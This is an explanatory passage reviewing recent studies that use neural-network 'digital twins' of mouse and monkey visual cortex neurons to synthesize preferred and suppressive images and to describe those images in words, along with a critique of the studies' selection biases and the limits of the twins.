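The linear model was the same network without its nonlinear steps. The photograph was the one the twin ranked highest among 5,000 new ones. In most cases the synthesized image produced the strongest response, which is good evidence that the twin had captured something about the neurons that the simpler models had not.

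However, the choice of neurons favored this result. Among neurons with reliable responses that both models predicted fairly well, Walker and colleagues chose those for which the twin had the largest advantage over the linear model. We therefore can't infer from the figures what share of all V1 neurons prefer something other than a Gabor pattern. The last three comparisons also come from a single mouse.

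The best photographs often closely resembled the synthesized images, so the preferred patterns occur in natural scenes, but rarely. The twin predicted that only 1.6% of photographs would produce more than half of a typical neuron's response to its synthesized image, and only 0.04% would produce more than three quarters. An experimenter who showed a few hundred photographs would probably miss them.

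### Features that suppress a neuron

The search for a neuron's preferred image can also be reversed to find images that make the neuron fire as little as possible. This is informative only if the neuron has some baseline activity. A neuron that is silent while the animal views a gray screen can't fire any less, just as a unit's activation after a ReLU can't fall below zero.

Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, used twins to study both ends of the range in monkeys. They had recordings of 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 from animals looking at thousands of photographs. After training the twins, they kept the neurons whose average responses to new photographs had a correlation of at least 0.4 with the twins' predictions. This left 443 in V1 but only 205 in V4. They then used the twins to predict each neuron's response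 to 1.2 million photographs.

Some neurons responded strongly to a few photographs and hardly at all to the rest. Others, including about four fifths of the V4 neurons that remained, had graded responses and usually fired even when the screen was gray. In these neurons, the least exciting photographs resembled one another about as much as the most exciting ones did. A V4 neuron might fire faster for one kind of curved outline and slow down for a particular texture. In V1, the suppressing patterns differed from the preferred ones in spacing and texture, not just in having stripes at right angles to them.

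Features that suppressed one neuron often excited another, and this was true in three visual areas of the mouse. Franke and colleagues propose that each of these neurons signals where an image lies between two features, instead of detecting a single feature.

To test this idea, they measured how similar each of about 200,000 images was to a neuron's most and least exciting images. For V4 neurons with graded responses, these two similarities explained an average of 23% of the variance in the twin's predictions, compared with 4% for similarity to two random images. Both features clearly matter, but they leave 77% of the variance unexplained, so describing a neuron by what excites and suppresses it is still only a rough description.

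Franke and colleagues used test photographs for which they already had recordings, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4, rather than showing the animals the extreme images. For each neuron, they looked up the recorded responses to the photographs that the twin ranked highest and lowest. In neurons with graded responses, the highest-ranked photograph usually evoked one of the strongest responses, and the lowest-ranked one usually pushed the firing rate below its baseline. For the other neurons, the twin could pick out the strongest response but not the weakest, presumably because most of their responses were about equally weak.

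One reviewer pointed out that nearly half of the V4 neurons failed the accuracy test, and that nobody had checked the twin's predictions for the much larger set of photographs. Franke and colleagues replied that they drew conclusions only from neurons the twin predicted well. They attributed the failures partly to V4's greater complexity and partly to the model, which did not account for what surrounded each image or came before it.

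Leaving out the poorly predicted neurons keeps the results reliable but makes them less representative of V4. The excluded neurons may well have the most complicated preferences. Physiologists introduce the same kind of selection when they study only cells with clear tuning.

### Testing a V4 twin on the same day

Walker and colleagues could find their neurons again the next day, but an electrode that is reinserted for each session will normally lose them. In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted the whole procedure into one day. They recorded while a monkey looked at photographs, trained a twin and picked the six neurons it predicted best. They then synthesized an image for each neuron and showed the images to the monkey before taking the electrode out. They checked that each neuron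 was still the same by comparing the shape of its spikes and its responses to a repeated set of photographs.

For each neuron, the control images were the seven crops from 5,000 new photographs for which the twin predicted the strongest responses. The crops were matched to the synthesized image in size, position and contrast. Across 55 neurons, the synthesized image produced a stronger average response than these crops did. The twin's predictions were about as accurate for the synthesized images and crops as for ordinary photographs, with an average correlation of 0.61 in both cases.

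The full study covers 1,224 neurons from 100 sessions with two monkeys. The 55 neurons in the test are less than 5% of that total and all come from one monkey. Their responses were also among the easiest to predict. For the whole set, the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses was only 0.43. The synthesized images for the other neurons are reasonable hypotheses with much less support.

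Willeke and colleagues used the images to study how V4 is organized. Neurons along the same electrode track, which ran straight down through the cortex, tended to have similar preferred images. Overall, the images fell into groups, such as fur, grids, curves and eye-like shapes. They noted that these groups looked much like the features that units in image classifiers prefer, and suggested that brains and artificial networks may process images in similar ways.

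The twin's design could explain some of that resemblance. The twin is a ResNet-50 already trained to classify photographs, with a simple readout added for each neuron. An image can excite the twin only through the classifier's features, so it may look like those features even if the neuron responds best to something somewhat different. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study, called the evidence generally solid but asked for more controls, especially for the effect of modeling choices. One such control would be to repeat the analysis with a twin trained only on the recordings.

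### From images to words and back

A set of preferred images still leaves someone to work out what the images have in common. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, automated this step for 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons:

1. The twin predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, and the program selects the 15 most exciting and, for neurons with graded responses, the 15 least exciting.
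2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, describes each photograph in detail. It then reads the descriptions, without the pictures, and writes a short account of what excites or suppresses the neuron.
3. An image generator makes new pictures from this account.
4. The program rotates, shifts and resizes each picture to get the most extreme response from the twin.

The fourth step is needed because the written descriptions often had the right feature but not its exact position, size or angle. As a baseline, the researchers made the same adjustments to random photographs. The table gives the share of neurons for which the pictures produced responses in the top or bottom 5% of the twin's responses to natural images.

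| Area and target | Pictures made from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V1, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

Suppression in V1 was much harder to describe. Lad and colleagues suggest that an image may fail to excite a V1 neuron in too many ways for a single description to cover. Ordinary language also lacks precise terms for the angle and spacing of stripes, and image generators may not reproduce these features accurately.

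The descriptions of V1 neurons mentioned oriented edges, the spacing of patterns, and contrast between light and dark. Physiologists have known about these preferences for decades. Lad and colleagues regard the match as a check that the method works, because they gave it no facts about V1. However, the instructions to Gemini asked about orientation and contrast, so it is less surprising that the descriptions mention them.

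The comparison with random photographs probably overstates the method's success. The first column counts a neuron if its best generated picture reached the target. One random photograph has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%, and the best of ten has a 40% chance. The 8.8% baseline therefore suggests that the random photographs got fewer attempts than the generated pictures. Even so, the generated pictures reached the top 1% for 84.4% of V4 neurons, compared with about 10% expected from the best of ten random photographs.

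Reaching the top 5% is also a fairly modest goal, because 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs are in that range. A description could be good enough to get there and still miss what makes the best photographs so effective. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the generated pictures with the 15 photographs the description was based on would be a stricter test.

The main limitation is that no animal saw the generated pictures. The results show that the descriptions capture what excites the twin. Whether they also describe the neuron depends on how well the twin predicts its responses to such pictures.

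### What a twin can get wrong

A twin may make poor predictions for images very different from those it was trained on. Walker and colleagues made this point about neural networks in general and gave it as the reason to test synthesized images in the animal. The risk is greatest for synthesized images because the search that produces them looks for extreme predictions, and some predictions are extreme only because they are wrong.

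Testing the pictures on a second twin can reveal errors that depend on one network's random starting weights or design. Franke and colleagues did this and found that largely the same images were extreme for both twins. But both twins learned from recordings of the same neurons, so they could share any error that those recordings did not correct.

The models that Lad and colleagues used also have much in common. The photographs came from ImageNet, the V4 twin was built on a classifier trained on ImageNet, and the models that wrote the descriptions and made the pictures were probably trained on many similar photographs. All of these models may work well on typical photographs of animals and objects but badly on, say, microscope images. These shared biases can't explain the whole difference between the columns, because the random photographs passed through the same twin, but they do make it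 uncertain whether the descriptions would hold for other kinds of images.

Even a successful test in the animal can leave a mistake in place. Suppose a neuron responds only to fur, with a firing rate of 10f, where f is the strength of the fur pattern. Suppose also that every training photograph with fur shows pointed ears of the same strength, e. A twin that computes

5f + 5e

then predicts every response to the photographs correctly. Training may even favor this solution, because researchers often penalize the sum of the squared weights, which is 50 here and would be 100 if all the weight were on fur.

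With total contrast fixed at f² + e² = 1, the twin's best image has equal amounts of fur and ears, about 0.71 of each, and a predicted response of 7.1. When the animal sees this image, the neuron's response is 7.1, exactly as predicted. But the ears contribute nothing, and an image with only fur would produce a response of 10. Comparing the image with the best photographs would not reveal the mistake, because fur and ears always occur together in them.

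The experimenter can find such errors by showing the animal edited versions of the image, each with one part removed. In this example, the twin predicts that removing the ears will lower the response from 7.1 to about 3.5, but the neuron's response stays the same. The experimenter can then add the recordings from the edited images to the next round of training. Walker and colleagues ran their loop only once, but suggested that further rounds could test images close to the preferred one.

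A twin also can't reproduce anything its training data leave out. Walker and colleagues added up each neuron's activity over half a second, so their twin predicts one number per neuron for each image. A twin of this kind for PIT would have predicted about the same response to textures and objects, so it could not have revealed that neurons there respond more to textures at first and more to objects later.

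Finally, a twin can predict a neuron's output accurately without working the way the brain does. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* compares eight types of twin that differ only in the part that processes the image. All were trained on the same V1 recordings from three freely running mice. The researchers then froze each twin and trained simple probe classifiers to read properties of new images from its internal activity.

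Two of the twins predicted the neurons' responses almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. Classifiers also detected a faint target about equally well from either twin. But when classifiers had to identify which of eight orientations a set of stripes had, they were right 78% of the time with the first twin and 61% with the second, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The internal units of the eight twins also differed in their tuning. At most one of these arrangements can match the mouse's brain in detail, and prediction accuracy doesn't show which one, if any, does.

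Better predictions tended to go with more readable information about orientation and contrast, so accuracy is somewhat related to what happens inside a twin. But this is a rough trend across only eight types, and it gives no reason to treat a unit inside the twin as a counterpart of a cell in the mouse.

This limits which experiments on a twin can replace experiments on an animal. A physiologist can use the twin's output to choose stimuli for a recorded neuron and then test them on that neuron. Removing a unit inside the twin shows how the twin produces its prediction, but the physiologist still has to silence a cell to learn what it contributes to the animal's vision.
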